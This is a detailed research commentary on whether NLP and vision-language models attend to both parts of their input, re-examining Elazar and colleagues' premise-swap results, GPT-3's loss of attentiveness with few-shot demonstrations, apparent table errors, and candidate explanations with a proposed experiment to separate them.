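This matches the correlations in the data. On VQA 2.0, the most common answer is right 24.2% of the time. Models that see only the image do no better than about 25%, but those that see only the question reach 40% (BLIP) and 42% (ViLT). On NLVR2, where guessing gives about 50%, neither the images nor the text helps on its own. The question-only figure for ViLT comes from the text of the appendix, because two entries in the appendix table seem to be swapped. The table lists ViLT at 50.7% on VQA 2.0 and BLIP at 42.2% on NLVR2, and the BLIP figure would be well below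 chance.

So, as on MNLI, the models depend more on the part that better predicts the answer. But the difference of about 25 points between image and question swaps overstates how much they ignore images, because the hand check suggests that even a perfect model would score only about 84% on image swaps, and possibly as low as 64%.

Question swaps are easy in the same way as passage swaps. If a question about the color of someone's shoes replaces one about whether it is raining, a model has to stop answering "yes" as soon as it recognizes what kind of answer the new question needs. It can do that without looking at the image or reading the question closely.

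### The disagreement with Srikanth and Rudinger

Srikanth and Rudinger, who edited premises by hand, concluded that full-input models do learn to use the premise. Elazar and colleagues summarize that verdict as "no reliance" on shortcuts and describe their own as dependent on the data and the model. They list several differences between the studies that might account for this:

| | Srikanth and Rudinger | Elazar and colleagues |
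|---|---|---|
| NLI datasets | SNLI and δ-NLI | RTE, MNLI and WANLI |
| Models | RoBERTa-base | twelve fine-tuned text models, plus prompted ones |
| Test items | items likely to contain clues | items with a non-neutral first answer |
| New premises | edited by hand, any label | swapped at random, neutral expected |
| Training | 2 epochs | 10 epochs |

No experiment has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matter. The choice of items should have made the hand-edited test harder, because it favored items whose clues pointed to the old answer. But the edited premises stayed close to the hypothesis in topic, so they looked more like the training data than random premises do. Extra epochs could help or hurt, because they give a model more time both to learn the task and to memorize clues. Running CAT on the same model after two epochs and after ten would be an easy way to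 test this.

The results themselves hardly conflict. Both studies tested RoBERTa-base, and the closest comparison is with the edits that made "neutral" the correct label. The model got 77% of those 100 items right. On MNLI, Elazar and colleagues found that it changed its answer after 73.4% of swaps. The measures differ, since CAT also counts changes to a wrong label, but the gap between the two figures is within the margin of error for the 77%, which is about 8 points either way with 100 items.

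The disagreement is mostly about how to describe a model that responds to a new premise about three quarters of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger wanted to know whether such models can use the premise at all, and that rate is enough to show that they can. Elazar and colleagues were looking for failures, and a model that fails one time in four fails often. "No reliance" also overstates Srikanth and Rudinger's claim that models overcome the clues "in many, but not all, cases".

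## Few-shot prompting: accuracy and attentiveness side by side

When Elazar and colleagues added three solved examples to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy on MNLI rose by 21 points, but its attentiveness to the premise, tested by swapping premises, fell by 27 points.

### Models and prompts

The few-shot experiments used nine models. The paper's "GPT-3" is text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model trained on code and then on following instructions. OpenAI has used the name GPT-3 for many models, and an earlier one wrote the WANLI pairs, so the GPT-3 results below apply only to text-davinci-003. The other eight models are T5 and Flan-T5 in four sizes each. The largest, called 3B for T5 and XL for Flan-T5, has about 3 billion parameters.

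All nine models are old. T5 dates from 2019, and Flan-T5 and text-davinci-003 from late 2022. Anyone can still download T5 and Flan-T5, but OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024. Elazar and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in November 2023 and revised it in October 2024. By then, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the GPT-3 experiment, so any new analysis of it depends on the answers they had already collected.

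The prompts for GPT-3 and Flan-T5 began with an instruction that named the labels and explained when to use each. In preliminary tests, these instructions substantially improved both accuracy and attentiveness. The T5 prompts followed the input format from T5's training.

Each prompt contained the instruction, then zero, one, two or three tuples of demonstrations drawn at random from the training set, and finally the pair to be labeled. A tuple has one example of each label, so prompts contained 0, 2, 4 or 6 demonstrations for RTE, QQP and PAWS, and 0, 3, 6 or 9 for MNLI and WANLI. All models used greedy decoding.

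Because every tuple covers all the labels, the design can't show the effect of a single demonstration or of several demonstrations with the same label. On MNLI, the smallest step is from no demonstrations to three.

### GPT-3 on MNLI

| Tuples | Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 77.4 | 62.0 |

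Demonstrations improved accuracy, and adding more improved it a little further. But accuracy alone doesn't show that GPT-3 kept its answer after 38% of the swaps with nine demonstrations, compared with 7% with none.

In the abstract, Elazar and colleagues write that GPT-3 "becomes less attentive with an increased number of demonstrations". Attentiveness does fall with each row of the table, but much less steadily than this wording suggests. The first tuple accounts for 26.9 of the 30.9 points of lost attentiveness, or 87%, and for 21.2 of the 23.7 points of gained accuracy. The next six demonstrations together lowered attentiveness by only 4 points, and the last three of those lowered it by half a point.

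The data therefore give much stronger support for a difference in attentiveness between some demonstrations and none than for a further drop with each added demonstration. This distinction matters in practice because someone who believed that every added demonstration lowered attentiveness might cut a prompt from nine demonstrations to three. On these figures, that would raise attentiveness by about 4 points and lower accuracy by 2.5 points.

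Sampling error can't explain a fall of 27 points. Even if only 300 items had counted in each run, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points. It is less clear how much the result depends on which demonstrations are used, because the paper doesn't report separate scores for different sets of demonstrations.

### GPT-3 on the other datasets

The combination of higher accuracy and lower attentiveness appears on only one of the five datasets:

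| Dataset | Number of labels | Accuracy, no tuples | Accuracy, three tuples | Attentiveness, no tuples | Attentiveness, three tuples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3 | 53.7 | 77.4 | 92.9 | 62.0 |
| WANLI | 3 | 58.3 | 58.1 | – | – |
| RTE | 2 | 74.7 | 88.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| QQP | 2 | 50.5 | 81.5 | – | – |
| PAWS | 2 | 71.7 | 78.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

On RTE and PAWS, accuracy rose and attentiveness stayed at or near 100%. The main results table leaves out WANLI and QQP, but Elazar and colleagues write that attentiveness fell on WANLI and stayed near perfect on both paraphrase datasets, PAWS and QQP. The only figures for WANLI and QQP are in an appendix table whose caption seems to be wrong. The QQP figures are 97.2% without demonstrations and 100% with one or more tuples.

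QQP is the most striking of these cases because accuracy rose by 31 points, more than on MNLI. Without demonstrations, GPT-3 scored below QQP's majority baseline of 63.2%. Demonstrations raised it above that baseline with no visible loss of attentiveness, so accuracy can rise a lot without attentiveness falling.

RTE, QQP and PAWS are not strong counterexamples, though, because they all have two labels, which makes random swaps an easy test for the same reason as with the fine-tuned models on QQP. GPT-3 could have come to rely much less on the first sentence in these datasets and still scored close to 100%. Here too, a fairer comparison would use only the MNLI pairs that the model labeled as entailment before the swap.

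WANLI is the only other dataset on which a fall in attentiveness could easily show up. GPT-3 did not become more accurate there when given demonstrations. Its accuracy was 58.3% with no tuples, 55.8% with one, 58.0% with two and 58.1% with three. A fall in attentiveness on WANLI would arguably be worse for someone using demonstrations than a fall on MNLI, because they would gain no accuracy in return. But the accuracy figures would not have led them to think the demonstrations were helping.

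### T5 and Flan-T5

Elazar and colleagues report attentiveness for six of the eight open models, with no tuples and with one:

| Model on MNLI | Accuracy, no tuples | Accuracy, one tuple | Attentiveness, no tuples | Attentiveness, one tuple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.7 | 74.9 | 92.9 | 66.0 |
| Flan-T5-base | 73.5 | 71.4 | 66.5 | 48.6 |
| Flan-T5-large | 86.8 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 89.5 | 89.2 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
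| T5-base | 85.6 | 40.1 | 76.6 | 51.4 |
| T5-large | 89.7 | 42.7 | 72.9 | 43.5 |
| T5-3B | 91.1 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 28.3 |

GPT-3 is the only model in the table whose accuracy went up. The two larger Flan-T5 models hardly changed on either measure. With one tuple, Flan-T5-XL was 14 points more accurate than GPT-3 and changed its answer after 98.6% of the swaps, so a model can be both accurate and attentive on MNLI. The swapped pairs also can't be too ambiguous for a good model to handle.

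Flan-T5-base's results are the closest to GPT-3's. With one tuple, its attentiveness fell by 18 points, meaning it responded less often to a new premise, while its accuracy fell by only 2. This suggests that demonstrations can lower attentiveness in models other than GPT-3, although the accompanying rise in accuracy may be specific to GPT-3.

All three sizes of T5, by contrast, lost more than 45 points of accuracy with one tuple and ended only 5 to 7 points above the majority baseline of 35.4%. Their attentiveness fell too, but this is not hidden inattention, because the low accuracy already shows that the models have mostly stopped doing the task. The low attentiveness scores may mean very little, since random guessing that strongly favors one non-neutral label can score 27.8%, about the same as T5-3B with one tuple.

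T5's scores without demonstrations also aren't zero-shot results in the usual sense, because the model had already trained on GLUE, a collection of labeled datasets that includes MNLI. T5-large got 89.7% accuracy and 72.9% attentiveness without demonstrations, while the version fine-tuned on MNLI got 89.3% and 71.5%. The two are practically the same model. Both had trained to label one pair at a time, so a prompt with three solved pairs before the new one was unlike anything in their training.

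The open models' results don't show whether more tuples cause more harm. Flan-T5-XL's accuracy on MNLI dropped from 89.2% to 37.8% with two tuples and was 32.2% with three, slightly below the majority baseline. On QQP, it stayed at 85.5% even with three tuples. QQP's questions are short and its tuples have only two examples, so prompt length may have caused the drop on MNLI. Only GPT-3 could still do MNLI with six or nine demonstrations, so any claim about a trend beyond the first tuple depends on its results alone.

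### The mislabeled table

The WANLI and QQP figures come from the appendix table mentioned earlier. Its caption describes them as ordinary accuracy, which they can't be. The full MNLI row for GPT-3 in that table is 94.6, 31.3, 26.0 and 25.6. The table also lists T5-base at 100% on RTE without demonstrations, where its ordinary accuracy is 67.5%.

The figures are probably default-label rates, as the caption suggests. According to the caption, the smallest T5 model has no "counterfactual accuracy" on RTE because it answers neutral to every original pair. That would be irrelevant to accuracy on unswapped pairs, but it makes sense if the table covers swaps and leaves out items where the model's first answer was the default label.

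The numbers also mostly fit this reading. A default-label rate can't exceed attentiveness on the same swaps, and 13 of the 16 MNLI figures in the table are below the matching attentiveness score. Two of the exceptions are small enough to be noise. The third is GPT-3 without demonstrations, where the table gives 94.6% and attentiveness is 92.9%. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3 points, so using different randomly drawn replacement premises is unlikely to explain the gap.

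RTE has a mismatch too. It has two labels, so the two measures should be equal, but GPT-3 without demonstrations scores 96.3% in one table and 99.5% in the other. Malformed replies could cause this, but not the MNLI gap, which goes in the other direction. The tables may come from separate runs with slightly different prompts or scoring. The published paper doesn't settle this, and the final conference version has the same caption.

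If the figures are default-label rates from comparable runs, subtracting them from the attentiveness scores shows where GPT-3's answers went after a swap on MNLI:

| Tuples | Same answer as before | Changed to neutral | Changed to something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | 31.3% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 3 | 38.0% | 25.6% | 36.4% |

The last column would consist of switches between entailment and contradiction, plus any malformed replies. With one tuple, GPT-3 would have had an attentiveness of 66.0% and would have called two unrelated sentences neutral, the default label, 31.3% of the time. Guessing evenly at random gives 66.7% and 33.3%. GPT-3's accuracy of 74.9% shows that it wasn't guessing on ordinary pairs, but by these two measures its answers to the swapped pairs would look much like guesses.

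This uncertainty doesn't make the finding look weaker, because on the stricter measure the first tuple would have lowered GPT-3's score by about 63 points instead of 27. Anyone who cites only the attentiveness figures may be understating how badly GPT-3 handled unrelated pairs once it had demonstrations.

On WANLI, the same table gives 94.3% without demonstrations, then 36.7%, 41.0% and 41.8% with them. The claim that attentiveness falls on WANLI is presumably based on these figures. But if they are default-label rates, they only show that GPT-3 answered "neutral" less often, and its attentiveness could have been anywhere from those values up to 100%. The figures also rise by 5 points between one tuple and three, which is another reason to doubt a steady decline.

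### Two scores for three tuples

GPT-3 with three tuples on MNLI has an attentiveness of 62.0% in the main results but 66.2% in a later table, where the same setting is the baseline for an experiment with swapped pairs as demonstrations. The accuracy is 77.4% in both. Each attentiveness score has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so redrawing the replacement premises is very unlikely to explain the 4.2-point difference.

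Different demonstrations could explain the gap, but the accuracy would then probably have changed by at least a tenth of a point, unless Elazar and colleagues reused the earlier figure. The text also contains a smaller error. It gives 62.5% as the "3-shot" result, but the table lists that figure for two tuples, or six demonstrations.

Whether attentiveness is lower with three tuples than with one depends on which of the two scores is used. With 62.0%, the scores for one, two and three tuples are 66.0%, 62.5% and 62.0%. With 66.2%, they are 66.0%, 62.5% and 66.2%, which show no trend. The same later table includes a prompt with four tuples in which half the demonstrations are neutral. GPT-3 scored 69.3% with that prompt, higher than with one ordinary tuple. The different mix of labels makes this only a loose comparison, but it gives little reason to think that each additional demonstration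 lowers attentiveness further.

It's also unclear whether the reported standard deviations include variation from the demonstrations. T5-large with one tuple has a standard deviation of 5.5 points on MNLI. It labeled 42.7% of the pairs correctly, and answering "neutral" every time would have been right for at most 35.4%, so it must have given at least 7% of the pairs a correct non-neutral label. That is about 700 items if the test used the whole development set of some 9,800 pairs. With that many scored items, new premises alone should produce a standard deviation below 2 points, so either the demonstrations changed between draws or the test set was much smaller.

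For GPT-3, the standard deviations with demonstrations are only 0.3 to 0.5 points, about what new premises alone would produce with several thousand items. The demonstrations may therefore have stayed the same throughout, or the choice of demonstrations may have mattered little. The 4.2-point gap between the two three-tuple scores is a safer guide to how much a rerun might differ. This gap is as large as the whole decline after the first tuple, but less than a sixth of the drop when the first tuple was added.

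On MNLI, text-davinci-003 changed its answer after about 93% of premise swaps when its prompt had instructions but no demonstrations. When the prompt also had three to nine demonstrations, with equal numbers of each label, the model changed its answer after 62% to 66% of swaps, and its accuracy rose from 54% to between 75% and 77%. These figures cover only one model, now discontinued, and one dataset.

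## Why demonstrations might lower attentiveness

With three demonstrations, GPT-3 labeled more MNLI pairs correctly but changed its answer less often when the premise was replaced. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized the benchmark's labels. There are at least three other possible explanations: the demonstrations may have changed how often the model answered "neutral", passed on shortcuts from the training set, or taught the format of the answers more than the task. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but an experiment could separate them because they lead to different predictions.

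### Memorized benchmark answers

MNLI's development set, including its labels, has been public for years, and OpenAI has not fully disclosed text-davinci-003's training data, so the model may have seen the test items before (contamination). Elazar and colleagues point out that memorized labels would raise accuracy on the original pairs but not on swapped pairs, which the model has almost certainly never seen.

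Memorization would make GPT-3 repeat its old answer after the premise changed only if GPT-3 could recall the label from the hypothesis alone. If it had memorized a label for each complete pair, it would have no label to recall for the new pair and would have to work out the answer. Recall from the hypothesis alone is possible in MNLI because workers wrote each hypothesis for one premise, so the hypothesis usually identifies the item.

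GPT-3's training data was the same with and without demonstrations, so contamination can explain the fall in attentiveness only if demonstrations help a model recall what it has memorized. Without demonstrations, GPT-3's accuracy was only 54% and its attentiveness was 93%, so if it had memorized the labels, it was making little use of them.

There is some evidence that demonstrations can prompt models to recall memorized text. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that 25 demonstrations brought out substantial memorization in most cases where the dataset was part of the training data. When demonstrations improved on zero-shot performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with the amount of memorized text that surfaced. But 25 demonstrations are many more than three, and this correlation doesn't show that recall caused the improvement. The models also did better on memorized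 items in nearly every setting, including zero-shot, so memory can help without any demonstrations.

GPT-3 had quite likely seen MNLI. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared datasets released before and after a model's training data was collected. GPT-3 models and several open ones did better on the older datasets, even after allowing for difficulty. On classification tasks where contamination was impossible, the models rarely beat the majority baseline by a significant margin. But this was true with and without demonstrations, so it doesn't explain a difference between the two.

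WANLI offers a rough check on whether memorization explains these results. It came out in 2022, the same year as text-davinci-003, so the model had less chance to memorize it. Demonstrations did not raise accuracy on WANLI, which is what one would expect if the gain on MNLI came from memory. But if the mislabeled appendix table contains default-label rates, the first tuple lowered GPT-3's rate almost as much on WANLI as on MNLI, which memorized labels can't easily explain. The check is only rough because an earlier GPT-3 model generated WANLI's pairs from patterns in MNLI.

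On the same reading of the table, about a third of the MNLI swaps changed GPT-3's answer from entailment to contradiction or the reverse. A model that recalled a label would repeat it after the swap, so memory doesn't explain those changes either.

If memory is the cause, the fall in attentiveness should occur mainly on memorized items. One way to identify these is to give the model a premise and check whether it can complete the original hypothesis word for word. The fall should also disappear on pairs written after the model's training, as long as their hypotheses alone predict the label about as well as MNLI's do.

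### A change in how often the model answers "neutral"

A model can score well on CAT by predicting entailment or contradiction only when the evidence is strong. The test counts only the pairs that the model first gives one of these labels, and after a swap the evidence is nearly always too weak, so the model switches to neutral. If demonstrations reduce the evidence the model needs to predict entailment or contradiction, its attentiveness can fall even though it weighs the premise exactly as before.

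Suppose a model scores 90 pairs of premises and hypotheses, of which 60 are entailments or contradictions and 30 are neutral. It gives a pair one point if the premise and hypothesis are related in a way that supports a non-neutral label, and another point if the hypothesis contains a clue to that label, such as "nobody". All 60 non-neutral pairs get the first point, and half of them also get the second. The neutral pairs get no points. Replacing the premise with a random one removes the first point but not the second.

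| | Two points needed for a non-neutral answer | One point needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs labeled non-neutral | 30 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 100% |
| Answers that change to neutral after a swap | 30 of 30 | 30 of 60 |
| Attentiveness | 100% | 50% |

The model assigns points the same way in both columns. Lowering the threshold makes it more accurate and less attentive, which is the pattern GPT-3 showed on MNLI.

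Demonstrations can certainly change how often a model gives each label. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied this in earlier GPT-3 models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They found three biases:

- **Majority label bias.** The model prefers labels that are common in the prompt. On a dataset with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the label of the single demonstration.
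- **Recency bias.** The model prefers labels near the end of the prompt. When three of four film reviews were positive but the last was negative, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- **Common token bias.** The model prefers words that are common in its training data. On the 14-topic dataset, it answered "book" 11 times more often than "artist", although the topics were equally frequent.

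Changing only the order of one set of four film reviews moved the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 54.3% to 93.4%.

Common token bias could affect a zero-shot prompt, which has no demonstrations to show how often each label occurs. Adding one tuple presents the three labels equally often, which might be enough to correct a preference for "neutral". This would also explain why later tuples made so little difference, since they repeat the same proportions. Recency bias could still matter if, for example, every prompt ended with a contradiction, because the model might then give that label too often.

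Elazar and colleagues don't report how often GPT-3 gave each label, but its accuracy limits how often it can have answered "neutral" without demonstrations. At most 35.4% of the pairs are neutral, so even if GPT-3 labeled all of those correctly, an accuracy of 53.7% requires correct non-neutral answers for at least another 18.3% of the pairs. It can therefore have answered "neutral" for at most about 82%. A program that guessed at random, answering "neutral" 82% of the time and splitting the rest evenly between the other labels, would have an attentiveness of 91%, close to GPT-3's 93%.

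The appendix table gives GPT-3 a default-label rate of 94.6%, while a program that guessed would have a rate of only 82%. If the 94.6% figure is what it seems to be, GPT-3 answered "neutral" more often for unrelated pairs than for ordinary ones, so the premise did affect its answers. The numbers fit a model that detects when two sentences are unrelated and answers "neutral" better than one that ignores the sentences and guesses.

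GPT-3's attentiveness was 3 points higher with the prompt in which half the demonstrations were neutral than with three balanced tuples in the same table, and its accuracy was nearly the same. More neutral demonstrations should raise attentiveness if label use is the cause, so this result gives a little more evidence for that explanation. However, the paper's two scores for three balanced tuples differ by more than 3 points.

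Zhao and colleagues measure label bias by replacing the test item with a string such as "N/A". After two balanced sentiment demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when it should have been 50%. They correct for this bias by dividing each label's probability by its probability for the replacement string, which raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. This probe doesn't carry over well to NLI, because "neutral" is arguably the right answer when both sentences are replaced this way.

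A better test is to adjust the labels until both prompts use them equally often. If p(l | x1, x2) is the probability that the model gives to label l, the adjusted answer is

answer = the label l with the highest w_l × p(l | x1, x2)

The weights w_l are the same for all pairs. One can choose them so that the zero-shot prompt produces as many neutral answers on the original pairs as the few-shot prompt does, then apply them to the swapped pairs. If the change in label use explains the whole fall in attentiveness, zero-shot attentiveness should drop to the few-shot level. If it stays near 93%, something else is responsible for the fall.

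### Shortcuts in the demonstrations

Demonstrations come from a training set that contains many shortcuts, and a model might learn some of these shortcuts from the prompt. If the only demonstration with "never" in its hypothesis is a contradiction, the model may treat "never" as a sign of contradiction and attend less to the premise.

Models can pick up such patterns very quickly. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted a shortcut. They added the same word or sentence to every demonstration with one chosen label, then to test items with a different label. A model that predicts the label from the planted text will get these items wrong.

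The main experiments used four demonstrations and tested two GPT-2 models and four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. When the planted text was a single common word, GPT-2-large's accuracy on a set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0%. Confusion alone would have lowered it to about 50%, the level of guessing, so the model must often have followed the word. When the text was added only to the demonstrations and the test items were ordinary, accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points, so the text's presence in the demonstrations does not by itself explain the large drop.

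The table shows the OPT models' accuracy on two sets of reviews and how many points they lost:

| Model | Films, accuracy | Films, planted word | Films, planted sentence | Products, accuracy | Products, planted word | Products, planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 | −5.8 | −21.8 | 90.1 | −7.8 | −49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 | −0.8 | −27.4 | 89.3 | −3.8 | −58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 | −8.5 | −23.6 | 89.0 | −5.4 | −49.2 |
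| OPT-13B | 96.0 | −20.6 | −33.7 | 92.3 | −24.4 | −34.6 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts in the prompt. The largest OPT model did so in most of their comparisons, but when the shortcut was a sentence planted in product reviews, its performance dropped the least.

Two of their other results fit the GPT-3 pattern. In a prompt with eight demonstrations, planting the text in one did more harm than planting it in half of them. The loss also generally shrank as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. If a model learned a shortcut from one or two examples and further examples didn't strengthen it, attentiveness would fall sharply at the first tuple and only a little afterwards.

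However, the clues in MNLI are much weaker than a planted sentence. Of the development-set pairs that contain a negation, 48% are contradictions. If the training set is similar and exactly one demonstration in a random tuple contains a negation, that demonstration is the contradiction only about half the time, and otherwise the tuple links negation to the wrong label. A model would therefore learn a mixture of right and wrong rules from random tuples, and it is hard to see how the wrong ones would help raise accuracy by 21 points.

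Tang and colleagues also left out NLI, because models of the time did poorly on it with demonstrations alone. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) included MNLI in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* and used clues that occur naturally in it. They merged neutral and contradiction into non-entailment and wrote prompts with 16 demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every non-entailed hypothesis might contain a negation, while no entailed one would. The labels were "0" and "1" and the prompt had no instruction, so it was consistent with using either feature to predict the label.

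They then tested the models on 1,200 items where the two rules disagree, such as an entailed hypothesis with a negation. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the shortcut instead of the entailment relation. A value near 50% means no clear preference.

| Shortcut | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between premise and hypothesis | 69.5 | 39.2 |
| Hypothesis longer or shorter than the premise | 52.3 | 27.3 |
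| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9 | 34.7 |

The davinci model is the original GPT-3, and text-davinci-002 is a version trained to follow instructions. Si and colleagues write that davinci tends to prefer shallow features on tasks with two-part inputs. In MNLI, it prefers word overlap and, even more strongly, the genre of the text, but not negation, the best-known clue in the dataset.

The results for text-davinci-002 matter more here because text-davinci-003 is its direct successor. Text-davinci-002 followed the entailment relation more often than any of the shortcuts, even though the demonstrations supported both equally. Some of the 34.7% for negation may be ordinary mistakes rather than reliance on the shortcut, because with only two labels, every mistake on these items counts as following the shortcut.

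In another experiment, they replaced half of the ambiguous demonstrations with ones that contradicted the shortcut. Averaged over the tasks, this raised text-davinci-002's use of the intended feature from 59.1% to 68.5%. Adding an instruction instead raised it to 71.3%. If eight demonstrations that contradict a shortcut change feature use by about 9 points, three random demonstrations seem unlikely to teach a shortcut strong enough to lower attentiveness by 27 points. The prompts in the CAT experiments also had instructions and meaningful label words, both of which made text-davinci-002 more likely to use the intended feature.

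Demonstrations might still make a model use a shortcut it has already learned. Three MNLI pairs may be enough for it to recognize the dataset's style and start giving hypotheses the labels that people usually give similar ones. This would combine shortcuts with memory, and the demonstrations wouldn't need to contain the clues that the shortcut relies on.

If the shortcut comes from the demonstrations themselves, attentiveness should vary with their wording. Demonstrations full of typical clues should lower it most, and those without clues should hardly lower it. The answers that stay the same after a swap should also follow the particular clues in the prompt, including the misleading ones.

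### Format and label words

Correct labels seem to matter surprisingly little in demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared prompts with 16 correctly labeled demonstrations to prompts with the same texts and randomly chosen labels. They tested six language models, each with two ways of choosing an answer, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. In most cases, randomly labeled demonstrations were still much better than none.

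To find out what did help, they changed other aspects of the demonstrations:

- Replacing the texts with random sentences from elsewhere cost most models another 3 to 16 points.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model chose its answer in the ordinary way, by predicting the label from the text.
- Showing only the texts or only the labels, which breaks up the format, was about as bad as having no demonstrations or worse.

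They conclude that demonstrations mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to pair the two. The model already knows most of the task from its training. They also find a clear benefit with as few as four demonstrations and little further gain beyond eight. GPT-3's accuracy on MNLI follows much the same pattern.

Later work has weakened the claim that the labels hardly matter, and Min and colleagues themselves report that random labels caused a loss of nearly 14 points in their most extreme case, a set of financial news sentences. They also cite Kim and colleagues (2022), who found that reversed labels hurt classification substantially. Si and colleagues mention two 2023 studies, by Wei and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, in which models became able to follow reversed or meaningless labels as they grew larger. A large model such as text-davinci-003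 might therefore learn more from the labels than the smaller models Min and colleagues tested. They also used the original version of GPT-3, and only predicted that instruction-following models would behave the same way.

None of this work measured attentiveness, so the link to CAT is speculative. Demonstrations might lower attentiveness by narrowing what the model takes "neutral" to mean. The instruction in the MNLI prompt defines the label broadly enough to cover unrelated sentences, but in an ordinary tuple the two sentences in each pair share a topic, even in the neutral pair. A model that follows the demonstrations more than the instruction may treat "neutral" as the label for a plausible extra detail. It would then have no obvious label for an unrelated pair, such as the barking dog and the shuffling men, and would choose one for some incidental reason.

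This would explain why many of GPT-3's answers seem to have switched between entailment and contradiction. It also fits the two larger Flan-T5 models, whose scores hardly changed with one tuple. These models had already been trained on many tasks with instructions, so three more examples may not have changed how they interpreted the labels. But a model that never overused "neutral" would also have shown no change, so these results don't support one account over the other.

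If demonstrations lower attentiveness through their format and label words, random labels should lower it about as much as correct ones. Even pairs of random sentences might lower it, provided they have the same layout and the same three label words.

### Recent studies of added demonstrations

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of CAT on newer models with and without demonstrations, so it is unknown whether current models show the effect. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured accuracy instead, and several found that adding demonstrations can lower it.

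*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), which deals with NLI, is the closest in subject. It reviews earlier work and finds that more examples don't consistently help, especially in smaller models, and that there is no clear consensus on how to prompt such models for the task.

Correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of demonstrations and gave each new input its correct answer. Accuracy on sentiment, logic and math problems often dropped substantially, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks.

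*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of models that take both images and text can fall below chance as the number of demonstrations grows. Only some of the models showed this drop, so someone who tests a long prompt on one model and then uses it with another could lose most of the accuracy without noticing.

Prompt length is one likely cause of lower attentiveness. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) looked at cases where demonstrations were already less useful than other methods. Replacing random demonstrations with ones retrieved from the training data lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved demonstrations, to bring the prompt back to its earlier length, restored accuracy to about 68.1%. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that going from a few demonstrations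 to hundreds did not improve results on some tasks and led to more answers in the wrong format.

Other tasks benefit from long prompts. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), the open model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct kept improving on a task with 77 labels until it had about 50 to 70 demonstrations per label. Changing the order of the demonstrations still shifted accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

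These results do little to explain GPT-3's loss of attentiveness. Most of that loss came with three short pairs, so prompt length is an unlikely cause. Ordinary testing also reveals the problem when accuracy collapses, but GPT-3's accuracy on MNLI went up. A model could gain accuracy from long prompts while losing attentiveness, but none of these studies would have detected that.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

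The best model for this experiment is an open one that provides the probability of each label. It first has to be less attentive when given ordinary demonstrations, because otherwise there is no effect to explain.

The experiment needs two datasets, each with about 1,000 pairs. One is a sample of MNLI's development set. The other consists of new pairs that are written after the model's training data was collected and are kept offline until the test. Workers should write the hypotheses in the same way as for MNLI, so that a hypothesis-only classifier does about equally well on both datasets. Otherwise, as with WANLI, a difference in the model's results could come from weaker shortcuts in one dataset rather than from the lack of memorized answers.

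Every prompt has the same instruction and zero, one, two or three tuples. Each run uses the same items and the same replacement premises. The demonstrations come in four versions:

1. Ordinary pairs from the matching dataset, with correct labels. The new dataset needs some extra pairs for this.
2. The same pairs with their three labels shuffled at random within each tuple. The labels stay balanced, and on average one in three is still correct.
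3. Correctly labeled pairs whose hypotheses give nothing away, meaning that a hypothesis-only classifier assigns each label a probability of about a third.
4. Pairs of random sentences from an unrelated source, with one random label of each kind per tuple.

Version 3 could also pair the same hypothesis with three different premises, each with a different label. This removes the shortcut completely, but it also shows the model that the premise decides the answer, so an improvement could come from the model learning this.

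For each run, researchers should record accuracy, the share of each label among the original answers, attentiveness, the default-label rate and the number of malformed replies. They can then adjust the zero-shot label shares with the weights described earlier, which takes no new queries. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the fall in attentiveness from zero-shot to few-shot prompting:

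| Explanation | Label shares matched | Labels shuffled | Hypotheses without clues | Random sentences | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | stays | stays | stays | shrinks | disappears |
| Change in label use | disappears | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Shortcuts in the demonstrations | stays | shrinks | disappears | disappears | stays |
| Format and label words | mostly stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |

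The change in label use and the effect of format are the hardest explanations to separate, because learning which labels are possible probably includes learning how often to use them. Matching the label shares shows how much of the fall in attentiveness comes from label frequency alone. Any fall that remains in all the other versions would suggest an effect of format, but only because the other explanations had been ruled out.

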